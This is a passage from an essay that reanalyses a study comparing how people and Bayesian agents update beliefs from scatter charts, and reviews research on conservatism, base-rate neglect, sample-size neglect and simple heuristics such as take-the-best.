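The factor of 1.73 against the informed agent compares average answers, but an analyst deciding whether to trust their own reading of a chart needs to know how far off a single answer is likely to be.

Whether people out-reason a Bayesian depends on the spread of their answers as well as the average. The root mean square error combines the two into a typical size for one answer's error. Koonchanok and colleagues don't report this figure, but their published averages, sensitivities and spreads allow a rough estimate.

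| Extremeness of the sample | One person | Informed agent | Flat-prior agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔR = −0.4 | 15.6 | 13.0 | 12.9 |
| ΔR = 0 | 14.0 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| ΔR = +0.4 | 14.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |

A single person does worse than both agents in every row, including the two with badly misleading samples. On the same figures, one person's typical error falls below the informed agent's only once the sample is off by about 0.8. It falls below the flat-prior agent's once the sample is off by about 0.44 upward or 0.52 downward. The calculation assumes, as the study's regression does, that the spread is the same at every level of extremeness, and it leaves out lasting differences between participants and between topics.

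Averaging several people's answers would remove much of the spread. If their errors were independent, the average of two people would beat a single informed agent at ΔR = +0.4. But two informed agents could use those two people's priors, and the agents' average would still beat the people's. It would take about five people for their average to beat that of five agents using their priors.

Other studies of belief updating also find that a group can look much better than its members. *A Bayesian Cognition Approach* (2019) concludes that people who saw simple charts of survey results updated rationally on average, although individuals often departed from Bayes' rule. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses older experiments in which people guessed which of two cages a handful of balls came from. Average choices were close to Bayesian, but people differed considerably, and only the best group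 nearly matched the ideal. The human advantage on extreme samples is best understood as a finding about crowds. The title *Trust Your Gut* is advice to an individual, but somebody working alone doesn't have a crowd's average to use.

### Were the agents ideal?

An ideal agent needs a correct likelihood, but Koonchanok and colleagues describe theirs only as the one "implied by the sample observed by the participant". They don't say whether the calculation allowed for the slope itself to vary.

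This matters because the published model draws the slope β from a distribution with standard deviation σ. If every chart gets its own slope, even a chart with a million dots shows only one slope, so the average slope μ remains uncertain. For name lengths, σ was 0.236. A viewer whose prior for μ had a standard deviation of 0.2 should give one such chart a weight of at most 0.42, however many dots it contained. An agent that ignored the variation in slopes between charts would trust large samples far too much, and a person who trusted them less would be closer to the correct Bayesian answer.

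The slopes may not have varied in this way, though. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* gives the same equations with σ = 0.29 and counts a sample as misleading if its fitted slope is at least 0.175 from the true one. If a new slope were drawn for each sample, about 55% of samples should be that far off, even very large ones. In the paper's simulations, the rate was 37.3% for samples of nine dots but only 7.1% for samples of forty, which suggests that the slope stayed fixed.

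The 2024 figures support the same conclusion. If two quantities are unrelated, sampling noise alone puts about 18% of samples at least 0.4 from zero, averaged over charts of 7, 15 and 30 dots. The study reports 14% for all topics together, so there is little room for another source of variation. But if the slopes were fixed, it is unclear what participants were estimating when they set σ.

The agent's response to sample size raises a more specific doubt. Bayes' rule gives larger samples more weight, but in the workshop version by Koonchanok and Reda, the informed agent's sensitivity hardly changed with sample size. Dividing each sensitivity in that version by the flat-prior agent's gives approximate weights on the sample:

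| Dots in the chart | Informed agent | People | Bayes' rule with a prior worth 19 dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 15 | about 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 30 | about 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The last column shows the weights that Bayes' rule would give if a person's prior knowledge carried as much information as 19 dots. People's average weights follow these closely, while the informed agent's weights don't follow any such pattern. If the slopes did vary from chart to chart, the correct weights would still rise with sample size, but less steeply.

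If these figures are right, people responded to sample size as a Bayesian should, but the calculation used as the ideal did not. The researchers attribute the human advantage to departures from Bayes' rule, but some of it may have come from following the rule more closely than the calculation did. The match is between averages, so it doesn't show that any individual reasoned this way. The finding also contrasts with Jessica Hullman's account in *What should we expect in comparing human causal inference to Bayesian models?*, where people judging cause and effect from charts strongly discounted sample size.

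### The informed agent had the same stated prior

The best reply to these objections is that the informed agent started from each participant's own stated prior, so the crowd-based true values helped both. The agent was also given the same dots, yet it gave extreme samples more weight, about 0.60 against 0.46 for people. Shared beliefs alone can't explain that difference, so people must have done something with the chart that the agent didn't.

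But the difference is small enough to have several ordinary explanations. Assuming the agent was an ideal Bayesian for the priors it received, people's weight of 0.46 would also be ideal if their real priors were about 25% narrower than the ones they set with the sliders, or if they took in only 56% of the dots. He and colleagues propose an explanation of the second kind, based on eye movements.

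There is good reason to doubt that the sliders captured people's priors so precisely. The group's earlier study, *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, describes the second slider of the same device as controlling how widely the dots spread around the line. Someone who was sure that name lengths are unrelated, but who expected the dots to be scattered, might well have moved that slider toward "uncertain". The informed agent would then have treated a firm belief about the slope as a weak one and relied too heavily on the sample.

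The study reports that people were overconfident about σ, which seems to count against this, because their stated priors should then have been too narrow. But that finding is hard to reconcile with the published numbers. The reported error of 33.1 points is about 0.2 on the slider. The true σ was 0.166 for alcohol and stress and 0.146 for social media and sleep, so nobody could have set it 0.2 too low on either topic. Under the printed scoring formula, a positive score means that people set σ too high. If that reading is correct, they stated too much uncertainty, and the informed agent's priors were probably too weak.

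Two sliders also can't express every belief. A person might think that most odd pairs of quantities have no relationship, while a few have a strong one. The sliders would turn this into a single bell curve, so the agent would lack the person's reason for dismissing a moderate correlation between name lengths.

Hullman distinguishes four sources of error. The difference between the person and the agent could come from the prior, from reading the chart or from updating, but the experiment measured only the combined result. Participants were told that small samples could be noisy, but not how noisy they were or how often the questions concerned unrelated quantities. A rational agent would need to know both. Hullman also suggests measuring how much noise people add when they translate their beliefs into numbers, which would show how far to trust the stated priors.

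If people could spot misleading data, they should discount extreme samples more than equally surprising samples that are faithful. The published results don't show this. The regression fits a straight line to each estimator's response to extremeness, and the line for people is less steep than the Bayesian's. A person who gave the same low weight to every chart of a given size would produce the same line.

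The group's earlier experiment came closer to testing selective discounting. The researchers predicted that stating a belief beforehand would help most with small, misleading samples. Doing so raised the share of correct conclusions from 44.5% to 54%, but they found no evidence that the benefit was larger for misleading samples than for faithful ones. We would expect this if thinking about one's prior improves judgement in general. It does not support the idea that people can detect when they should ignore the data.

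## How do people weigh evidence from samples in other experiments?

In the chart study, people gave small samples much less weight than large ones. Their sensitivity to misleading data was 9.4 with seven points and 20.2 with thirty. This is surprising because experiments since the 1970s have often found that people pay too little attention to sample size. Researchers have also disagreed about whether people generally react too much or too little to evidence. Under-reacting is an advantage on extreme samples, which are especially likely to mislead people who over-react.

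### The law of small numbers

In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers* (1971), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked fellow psychologists to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had given a statistically significant result, with a z-score of 2.23. The psychologists then estimated how likely a repeat with 10 more people was to be significant on its own, by a one-sided test. The median answer was 85%. A better answer is about 48%, because a smaller group gives a noisier result. Only 9 of the 84 respondents answered between 40% and 60%.

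The law of large numbers implies that a large random sample will probably resemble its population. The psychologists seemed to expect the same of small samples. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions, the average IQ of a city's children is 100, and the first of 50 children tested scores 150. The other 49 should still average 100, so the expected sample average is 101. Many people say 100, as though low scores were bound to follow and cancel the high one.

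In *Subjective Probability* (1972), Kahneman and Tversky explained such answers by the representativeness heuristic, judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles its supposed source. They asked students whether a hospital with about 15 births a day or one with about 45 would have more days when over 60% of the babies were boys. Most students expected about the same number, but the small hospital should have about 55 such days a year and the large one about 25. A group with 60% boys resembles the general population equally closely whatever its size, so a person who judges by resemblance has no reason to consider size.

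Someone who read charts this way would trust a sample of seven dots as much as one of thirty, so they would do badly on extreme samples, which are mostly small.

### Conservatism

Ward Edwards, another psychologist, had found the opposite error in the 1960s. In his best-known problem, one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Participants then estimate how likely it is that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

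The odds start at 1 to 1. Each red chip multiplies them by 7/3 and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. People typically say between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this conservatism, and estimated that people need between two and five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

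Conservatism predicts that people have an advantage over a Bayesian on extreme samples. The mostly blue bag yields eight or more red chips about 1% of the time. When that happens, a person who is 75% sure of the wrong bag is less mistaken than a Bayesian who is 97% sure.

### How base-rate neglect and conservatism can both be real

Kahneman and Tversky's later work seemed to contradict Edwards. In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), they told one group of participants that a set of personality descriptions came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group that the numbers were reversed. One description, of a man called Dick, was useless for telling the professions apart. Both groups gave him about a 50% chance of being an engineer, although the right answers were 70% and 30%. Without any description, people used the proportions correctly. Giving too little weight to how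 common something was before new evidence arrived is called base-rate neglect.

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2022), in *Mental Models and Learning*, found that base-rate neglect persisted in a laboratory task even when participants could see feedback on which answers worked best.

The two biases look incompatible because conservatism makes beliefs move too little and base-rate neglect often makes them move too much. But they affect different parts of the calculation. The economist David Grether separated them in 1980 with an equation that researchers still use:

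log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + c × log likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. In Bayes' rule, a and c both equal 1. Base-rate neglect means that a is below 1, and conservatism about evidence means that c is below 1.

Suppose a person gives the prior a weight of a = 0.5 and the evidence a weight of c = 0.6, and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the prior probability is 50%, the log prior odds are zero, so base-rate neglect has no effect. The person answers 79% when Bayes' rule gives 90%, so they look conservative. If the prior probability is 10%, the person answers 55% when Bayes' rule gives 50%, so they seem to over-react, even though they underweight the evidence as much as before. Edwards' bags were equally likely at the start, so his problem could reveal conservatism but not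 base-rate neglect.

The same equation can be applied to the bell-curve model of the charts. If t is the standard deviation of the prior and s is the noise in the sample, the weight on the sample becomes

w = ct² / (ct² + as²)

The estimate therefore depends only on the ratio of c to a. In the chart study, people gave the sample a weight of about 0.46, while the informed agent gave it 0.60. If the agent was an ideal Bayesian, these weights imply a ratio of about 0.57 for people, which means they undervalued the sample more than they undervalued their own beliefs. A person with base-rate neglect alone would have a ratio above 1, and extreme samples would mislead them more than they would mislead a Bayesian.

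### Strength and weight

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky tried to explain when people are overconfident and when they are too cautious. They distinguished the strength of evidence (how striking it looks) from its weight (how reliable it is). For a series of coin spins, the strength is how lopsided the results are and the weight is the number of spins.

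In one experiment, researchers told students that a coin landed on one side 60% of the time, but not which side. The students saw various results and stated how confident they were that the coin favoured heads.

| Result | Bayesian probability that the coin favours heads | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 heads, 1 tail | 60% | 63% |
| 6 heads, 3 tails | 77% | 67% |
| 5 heads, 0 tails | 88% | 92.5% |
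| 19 heads, 14 tails | 88% | 60% |

Five heads in a row and 19 heads with 14 tails are equally good evidence to a Bayesian, because only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters. The students were nearly certain after the first result and barely persuaded by the second. Tripling the number of spins while keeping two-thirds of them heads raised the median answer by only about 4 points, when it should have risen by 17.

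This accounts for both older findings. People are conservative when they have a lot of unspectacular evidence and overconfident when they have a little striking evidence. Seven dots in a steep line are striking but unreliable, so a chart like that should make people overconfident. Griffin and Tversky's result therefore predicts that people will do especially badly on small, extreme samples, where the chart study found that they had an advantage.

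### Weak signals and strong signals

Later experiments mostly supported Edwards' finding. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, concluded that people usually infer too little from evidence. The review included more than 500 experimental conditions, from 21 papers, in which people had to choose between two possibilities using signals like Edwards' chips. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that none of the conditions with a single signal used one that pointed to the right answer less than 60% of the time.

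Their theory is that people usually know which way a piece of evidence should move their beliefs but aren't sure how far. They may know that a good poll helps a candidate, for example, but not how much. They estimate the strength of the evidence, know that the estimate is rough, and adjust it toward a strength that seems normal. As a result, they over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence.

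The strength of a signal, S, is the size of its log likelihood ratio. If strengths and people's estimates of them both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the average perceived strength is

perceived strength = k × S^β

where β is the variance of true strengths divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of people's errors. This is the formula for the weight on a sample again, applied one level up: the unknown quantity is now the strength of the evidence. A person who estimates strength perfectly has a β of 1 and behaves like a Bayesian. The less precise the estimates are, the further β falls below 1.

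Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific. Each participant saw one card from either a green or a purple deck and gave the probability that it came from each deck. In the main version, the decks were equally likely and had opposite mixtures of diamonds and spades. The researchers used 16 signal strengths, ranging from two nearly identical decks to two decks that each had 95% of their cards in one suit. They also used deck sizes of 337 and 1,665 cards, which made the exact answer hard to calculate.

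Participants treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The fitted values, k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, imply that people answer about 54% when the correct probability is 52.5%, and about 88% when it is 95%. People switch from over-reaction to under-reaction at about 64%, which explains why earlier experiments found so much conservatism.

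When the decks were identical, so the card was uninformative, 96% of participants said exactly 50%, which suggests the over-reaction wasn't just reluctance to give that answer. The distortion was greater among people whose answers were more erratic and among those who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, and it shrank with practice. All of this fits the theory that imprecise estimates cause the distortion.

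A second experiment with another 500 people varied the prior probability from one-quarter to one-half. The pattern remained, with a β of 0.61, and base-rate neglect was modest.

The third experiment used basketball instead of cards. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 fans a situation in a game between two unnamed teams, along with one team's chance of winning, then told them whether the next shots went in. The researchers took the correct probabilities from a calculator based on past games. Late in a game, a basket is much stronger evidence of who will win than it is early on. Fans understood this but didn't adjust enough. They reacted about 1.6 times as strongly as they should have in the first quarter and less than two-thirds as strongly as they should have in the fourth.

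### Betting and financial markets

In real markets, researchers can't observe the correct probabilities, so Augenblick and colleagues used a property of Bayesian beliefs instead. They defined movement as the sum of squared changes in a belief, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the current probability. For a Bayesian, average movement must equal the average reduction in uncertainty.

Suppose a team starts with a 50% chance of winning, and news will move this to 60% or 40%. Movement, the squared change in belief, averages 0.01 when the news arrives and 0.24 when the game ends. The total is 0.25, which equals the initial uncertainty, 0.5 × 0.5. Someone who over-reacts and goes to 70% or 30% will have an average total movement of 0.29, because their belief has to move further back when they are wrong.

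They applied this test to more than 5 million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and to S&P 500 options with 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018. News is usually weak evidence about the outcome early on and strong evidence later. In all five sports, prices moved too much early on and generally too little later. For basketball, the change came around the end of the third quarter, as it had for the fans. In the options market, it came about ten trading days before expiry.

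The market evidence makes it less likely that the card results come only from low stakes or unfamiliar arithmetic, but it is less direct, because a price isn't any one person's belief and base-rate neglect can also cause excess movement. What people consider a normal amount of news may also depend on the type of news. Kwon and Tang (2025) found that investors over-reacted more to categories of news in which extreme outcomes were more common. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that memorable outliers may raise the strength that people adjust toward.

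### Neglected features of a signal

The strength of a signal often depends on several features, such as the pattern in a chart and the number of points. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) models what happens when people attend to some of these features more than others. In the model, a person's impression of each feature is an average of its real value and a default learned from past experience. The more attention the feature gets, the closer the impression is to the real value.

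In one experiment, participants saw a firm's monthly profits and either judged whether the firm was good or bad or forecast its future profits. The researchers varied the size of the latest surprise in profits and the persistence of profits, which is how strongly one month's profits carry over into the next. If profits are very persistent, a good month is weak evidence about the firm's underlying quality. People judging the firm's quality essentially ignored persistence and behaved as though it were always about 0.6.

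In their model, when the typical profits of good and bad firms differ by one standard deviation of the monthly shocks, the strength of the evidence about quality is

S = (1 − ρ)ε + (1 − ρ)²/2

where ρ is persistence and ε is the size of the surprise. Suppose the real persistence is 0.9. A surprise of 0.5 then has a strength of 0.055, and a surprise of 2 has a strength of 0.205. Someone who assumes a persistence of 0.6, but reads the surprises correctly, perceives 0.28 and 0.88. They over-react to both, and the excess is larger for the stronger signal. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, conclude that neglecting a single feature produces the usual pattern of weak and strong signals, but neglecting several can break it.

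The corresponding mistake with a chart would be to notice the slope and neglect the number of dots. A viewer who did this would assume that every chart had a typical amount of data, so the steepest small samples would mislead them most.

Surprise may also affect whether people take in a signal. In an experiment by Aydogan, Baillon and colleagues (2025), participants misread 19% of the signals that contradicted their prior beliefs and acted as if they had missed 28% of all signals. If chart viewers missed 28% of the dots, an ideal weight of 0.60 would fall to about 0.52, roughly halfway to the 0.46 that Koonchanok and colleagues' results imply. Misreading contrary evidence would make viewers less likely to be misled by an extreme sample, but also less likely to correct a wrong prior.

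### Conservatism from a few mental samples

The explanations so far concern how people interpret outside evidence, but *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) proposes that conservatism can also arise when people turn their beliefs into numbers. It suggests that the brain doesn't store probabilities. To judge how likely you are to knock a coconut off its stand at a fair, you would remember or imagine a few throws and count the successes.

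With so few mental samples, the raw proportion would be unreliable. If the only throw you imagine succeeds, you shouldn't conclude that success is certain. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people correct for this with a general-purpose prior, which has the same effect as adding a number b of imaginary successes and b imaginary failures:

estimate = (successes + b) / (N + 2b)

Here N is the number of mental samples. With b = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. The correction moves extreme answers toward 50%, especially when N is small. It makes a person's probabilities less consistent with one another, but more accurate on average if the prior is about right.

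If a person's internal probability in Edwards' problem were the correct 97%, two mental samples and b = 1 would give an average answer of 73.5%, close to the answers people give. But this applies the model beyond its main evidence. Zhu and colleagues tested probability estimates about things like the weather, and people may update differently when they see drawn chips.

In a rival model by Costello and Watts, errors in memory cause the same pull toward 50%. Its average predictions for simple events match those of Zhu and colleagues' model, but the two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In two experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that their model fitted the average judgements better. Which model better fitted the spread of individual answers depended on the number of mental samples assumed.

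Participants in the chart study may have similarly pulled their answers toward the middle of the slider, which would have reduced their errors on extreme samples for the 12 unrelated topics. Drawing few mental samples would also make individual answers vary a lot, as they did. But the number of mental samples needn't depend on the number of dots, so the model doesn't explain why people discounted charts with few dots most.

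### Why did people discount the small charts?

In the bell-curve model, the ratio of the weight on the sample to the weight on the prior, w/(1 − w), is proportional to the number of dots, so going from 7 to 30 dots should multiply it by about 4.3. The other experiments suggest how much the ratio would rise for people as insensitive to evidence as the participants in those experiments. The figure for the chart study is based on treating the flat-prior agent's overall sensitivity of 31.4 as a weight of 1 at both sample sizes.

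| Source of the response to evidence | Increase in the ratio from 7 to 30 dots |
|---|---|
| Complete neglect of sample size | 1.0 times |
| Griffin and Tversky's students (two-thirds heads) | about 1.4 times |
| Augenblick and colleagues' card experiment | about 3.0 times |
| Bayes' rule | about 4.3 times |
| People in the chart study | about 4.2 times |

The comparison is rough, especially for the card experiment, which varied the mix of cards in the decks rather than the number drawn. Still, the chart participants' average response to sample size was far closer to Bayes' rule than the older research suggests. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2023) makes this more puzzling, because its model predicts over-reaction when signals are noisy and the situation is complex, and small charts are noisy.

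Prior knowledge is one possible explanation. Griffin and Tversky's students had no reason to expect one kind of coin over the other, but chart viewers had opinions about sleep and social media. Augenblick and colleagues warn that people may use their own beliefs differently from probabilities an experimenter gives them. Strong opinions probably explain some of the low weight on samples, since people resisted misleading charts more on high-consensus topics. But holding an equally firm opinion for every chart wouldn't make viewers notice sample size. Viewers who ignored size would have discounted large and small charts by the same amount.

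Explicit warnings explain the difference better. The tutorial told participants that small samples could be noisy, and in every trial they rated the sample's reliability before updating their beliefs. Bastianello and Imas drew people's attention to persistence, a neglected feature, by asking extra questions about it and having them describe persistent and short-lived processes from their own lives. People then responded more to persistence but less to the size of the surprise, so attention to one feature seems to come at the expense of another. A viewer thinking about the number of dots may likewise have paid less attention to how steeply they rose.

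The visual format may have helped too. Seven dots on a chart look sparse, whereas a summary such as "60% boys" looks the same for any number of babies. The moving grey samples also showed participants how much random samples vary, which people in a coin or hospital problem have to imagine. But a chart isn't enough by itself, because people in the research on causal judgements that Hullman describes looked at charts and still gave sample size too little influence. The finding by He and colleagues that people look at only some of the points doesn't explain the pattern, because sensitivity would not have doubled between 7 and 30 dots if viewers had taken in the same number from every chart.

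All the participants in the chart study had the warning, the reliability question and a visual display, so its results can't separate these explanations. A new experiment could show charts to one group and the same samples as numbers to another, leaving out the warning and the reliability question for half of each group. If people without those prompts trusted samples of seven points almost as much as samples of thirty, the advantage on small, misleading samples would depend more on the instructions than on intuition.

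## When do simple rules beat statistical models that use more information?

Edwards, Kahneman and Tversky measured people against Bayes' rule and treated departures from it as errors. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues instead ask how often a way of judging gives the right answer in the setting where people use it, an approach they call ecological rationality. On this view, a rule of thumb's accuracy depends on how well it fits the environment.

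Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, argue that a rule that ignores some information can be more accurate than a statistical model that uses all of it, even when gathering and processing the information takes no effort. Many researchers assume instead that people who use rules of thumb save effort but lose accuracy. If Gigerenzer and Brighton are right, people who discount a chart may be doing something sensible that a full calculation misses.

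### Take-the-best and tallying

Gigerenzer's group has studied two rules most closely. Both decide which of two options ranks higher on some measure, for example, which of two cities has more people. The rules use cues, which are facts that point toward one option or the other.

Tallying counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the option with more. Take-the-best, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein introduced in 1996, decides on a single cue:

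1. Go through the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is the share of past cases in which it pointed to the right option, leaving out cases where it favoured neither.
2. Stop at the first cue that favours one option.
3. Choose that option.

The table shows five past football matches and is adapted from an example in Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. A and B are the two teams in each match.

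| Match | Scored more goals recently | Higher in the league | Conceded fewer goals recently | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | neither | B |
| 2 | A | B | B | B |
| 3 | neither | B | neither | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | A |
| 5 | A | A | A | A |
| Validity of the cue | 3/4 | 4/5 | 2/3 | |

In a new match, team A has scored more and conceded fewer, but team B is higher in the league. Tallying predicts a win for A because two of the three cues favour it. Take-the-best predicts a win for B because it uses only league position, the cue with the highest validity.

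Linear regression weights each cue so that the weighted sum of the cues comes as close as possible to the past results. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the three weights are 0.40, 0.37 and 0.34. For the new match, the sum is 0.40 − 0.37 + 0.34 = 0.37, which is positive, so regression predicts a win for A. Unlike both simple rules, regression takes overlap between cues into account.

But five matches are very little data. Without match 3, league position alone accounts for every result, so the weights become 0, 1 and 0, and regression predicts a win for B. The predictions from tallying and take-the-best do not change.

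### The contests on 20 datasets

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the three methods on 20 datasets covering subjects such as house prices, the sleep of mammals and dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Half of the datasets came from a textbook on regression. Each method learned from part of a dataset and then made predictions about the rest, a procedure called cross-validation.

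Regression had the best fit to the cases it was trained on but, on average, made the least accurate predictions for new cases. Take-the-best predicted new cases most accurately, using only 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

Some researchers suspected that regression was too weak a comparison. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, describe a test on four of the datasets against stronger methods, including one that copies the answer from the most similar past case and two that build decision trees. Take-the-best predicted better at most or all sample sizes.

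In an earlier contest, on the populations of cities, a neural network and other complex methods did better than take-the-best when training data were plentiful. But the researchers had included the training cases in the test, so a method could score higher by memorising them. When Brighton repeated the comparison with separate test cases, take-the-best did better at every sample size.

The simple rules suit only some problems. Early work found that tallying does well when the cues predict the outcome only moderately, when they overlap, and when there are no more than about ten cases per cue. Take-the-best gives the same answers as a linear model if each cue's weight is larger than all the later weights combined, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The lower-ranked cues then can't outweigh a higher one even if they all disagree with it, so ignoring them doesn't change the answer.

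### Why a biased rule can predict better

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by dividing prediction error into three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias and variance mean the same here as they did for estimates from charts, where variance was the spread squared. A method has high variance if its predictions change a lot from one training sample to another. Noise is the randomness in the outcomes, which no method can predict.

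One demonstration used samples of 30 noisy readings from an invented year of daily temperatures that followed a cubic curve. A quadratic fitted to these samples is biased because it can't take the shape of a cubic, whereas a polynomial of degree 10 can, so it has no bias. The quadratic still predicted the temperatures better, because the more flexible polynomial also fitted the noise in each sample. Regression did something similar in the football example, when the loss of one match changed all its weights.

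Gigerenzer and Brighton also compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that accounts for overlap between cues when ordering them. They used two artificial environments with known true relationships. Take-the-best did better when every cue was as valid as possible, but worse when the cues were unrelated and their validity fell steeply, even though it had no bias in that environment. Variance accounted for nearly all of the difference in both cases. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe ignoring overlap as a bet that often succeeds in natural environments but can fail.

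A stable rule should lose its advantage as data accumulate, because variance falls. Parpart and colleagues found this when they reanalysed the house-price dataset of 22 houses and ten cues. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after 20 training comparisons and worse after 100.

Even ten years of financial data can be too noisy for a statistical model to beat a simple rule. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a study that tested equal division against 14 optimising methods on seven investment problems. The optimising methods based their estimates on ten years of stock data, but none consistently earned better returns than equal division.

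### When people's simple strategies are less stable

Take-the-best and tallying are stable because they extract so little from their training data. People's own simple strategies aren't necessarily stable. Eissa, Gold and colleagues (2022), in *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off*, asked 201 people online to look at 2, 5 or 10 coloured balls and decide which of two jars they came from, and analysed the answers of 198.

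In the hardest version, the rare colour made up 20% of one jar and 10% of the other. Drawing a rare ball doubles the odds that the sample came from the 20% jar, and drawing a common ball lowers them by a ninth. A sample with one rare ball therefore favours the 20% jar if it has five balls in total, but the 10% jar if it has ten.

Bayesian models best described 55% of participants in this version and 86% in an easier one, although many of these people gave the balls the wrong weights. They consistently leaned too far toward one jar (high bias), but their choices closely followed the strength of the evidence (low variance). Participants with simpler strategies, which went more directly from the pattern of balls to a choice, split their answers between the jars more like an ideal observer would (lower bias). But their choices varied in ways that the strength of the evidence didn't explain (higher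 variance).

This reverses the usual pattern for simple methods. The trade-off assumes each strategy is as well tuned as its complexity allows, and people's strategies often aren't. Eissa and colleagues also measured bias and variance against an ideal observer's choices rather than against the true jar, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those from the 20 datasets.

The participants in the chart study don't behave much like a stable rule either. Misleading samples had little effect on their average answer, as with a stable rule, but their individual answers varied widely, whereas take-the-best always gives the same answer to the same data. Gigerenzer and Brighton's account therefore fits the crowd's average better than a single viewer's answer.

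### Tallying as a Bayesian model with an extreme prior

Parpart and colleagues accept that simple rules can beat regression but deny that ignoring information is what helps. In their view, ordinary regression does worse because it has no prior, so it relies too heavily on a handful of cases. They support this by showing that a Bayesian model turns into tallying as its prior becomes infinitely strong.

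The proof starts from ridge regression, a standard method that keeps the weights small. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves cite it as a method that accepts some bias in exchange for lower variance. It chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

Here y is the list of past results and X is the table of cues. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the past results, and the second penalises large weights. This is equivalent to a Bayesian model in which each weight has a bell-shaped prior centred on zero with standard deviation η. The penalty θ equals σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so a narrower prior means a heavier penalty.

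Next, they assume that the direction of each cue is known. For example, a higher league position can help a team or make no difference, but it can't hurt. This assumption cuts off the negative half of each bell curve, and they call the result the half-ridge model.

As η shrinks toward zero, the data lose their influence, and the posterior for the weights, measured in units of η, approaches the prior. Under the prior, every weight has the same average size, η√(2/π), or about 0.8η. All the weights become tiny, but the choice between two teams depends only on the weights' relative sizes. These become equal, so the model reduces to tallying, which adds up cues with equal weights.

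This result holds only if the directions are known. In plain ridge regression, the relative sizes of the weights still depend on the data, no matter how strong the prior is. In the football example, they would approach 2:3:1 as the prior gets stronger.

Similarly, in the chart calculation, the weight on the sample falls to zero as the standard deviation of the viewer's prior does, so the viewer estimates the prior mean whatever the chart shows. Tallying corresponds to ignoring the chart, while ordinary regression corresponds to believing it completely.

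### Take-the-best as a limit

Take-the-best needs a different prior, about the overlap between cues. Parpart and colleagues build a model that makes a separate prediction for each cue. Each prediction has a direct weight for its own cue and cross-weights for the other cues, and the prior shrinks only the cross-weights.

With no prior, all three predictions for the new football match equal the regression answer of 0.37. With an infinitely strong prior, the cross-weights become zero, so each prediction depends on one cue, with a direct weight of 2v − 1, where v is the cue's validity. The predictions are then 0.50 from goals scored, −0.60 from league position and 0.33 from goals conceded.

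The last step is to apply a decision rule to the model's predictions. If the rule follows the prediction with the largest absolute value, it picks −0.60 and forecasts a win for B, as take-the-best does. If it counts positive and negative predictions, it forecasts a win for A, as tallying does. The prior removes the information about overlap, but the modeller has to add the rule that relies on a single cue. The result for take-the-best is therefore less complete than the one for tallying, which follows from the prior alone.

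### Which prior did best?

Parpart and colleagues tested both models on the same 20 datasets, using 10, 20 or 115 training comparisons and 1,000 random divisions of the data for each. Two datasets were too small for 115 comparisons. The half-ridge model did best with a prior of intermediate strength on every dataset and at every sample size.

Regression also beat tallying when both had the correct cue directions in advance. This suggests that tallying did well against ordinary regression largely because ordinary regression sometimes got a cue's direction wrong.

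The second model had to learn the directions from the data. With 10 or 20 training comparisons, tallying beat ordinary regression on 11 of the 20 datasets and take-the-best beat it on 18. But Parpart and colleagues report that priors of intermediate strength again did best on all 20. In their appendix, however, they say only that this was "usually" true for the version with the take-the-best decision rule.

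Ordinary regression uses no prior knowledge, so a simple rule can beat it without beating Bayesian inference in general. A Bayesian model with a suitable prior can do better than both. The same limit applies to the chart study, where people's average answer beat two particular Bayesian calculations on extreme samples.

### Who chooses the prior?

This argument relies on finding a suitable prior. Parpart and colleagues tried 21 strengths for the half-ridge model and chose the one that was most accurate on the test cases. They acknowledge that the best strength may vary from one subject to another. They also took the cue directions from the full datasets. Their simulations show that a better model exists, but not that somebody with ten past cases could have found it.

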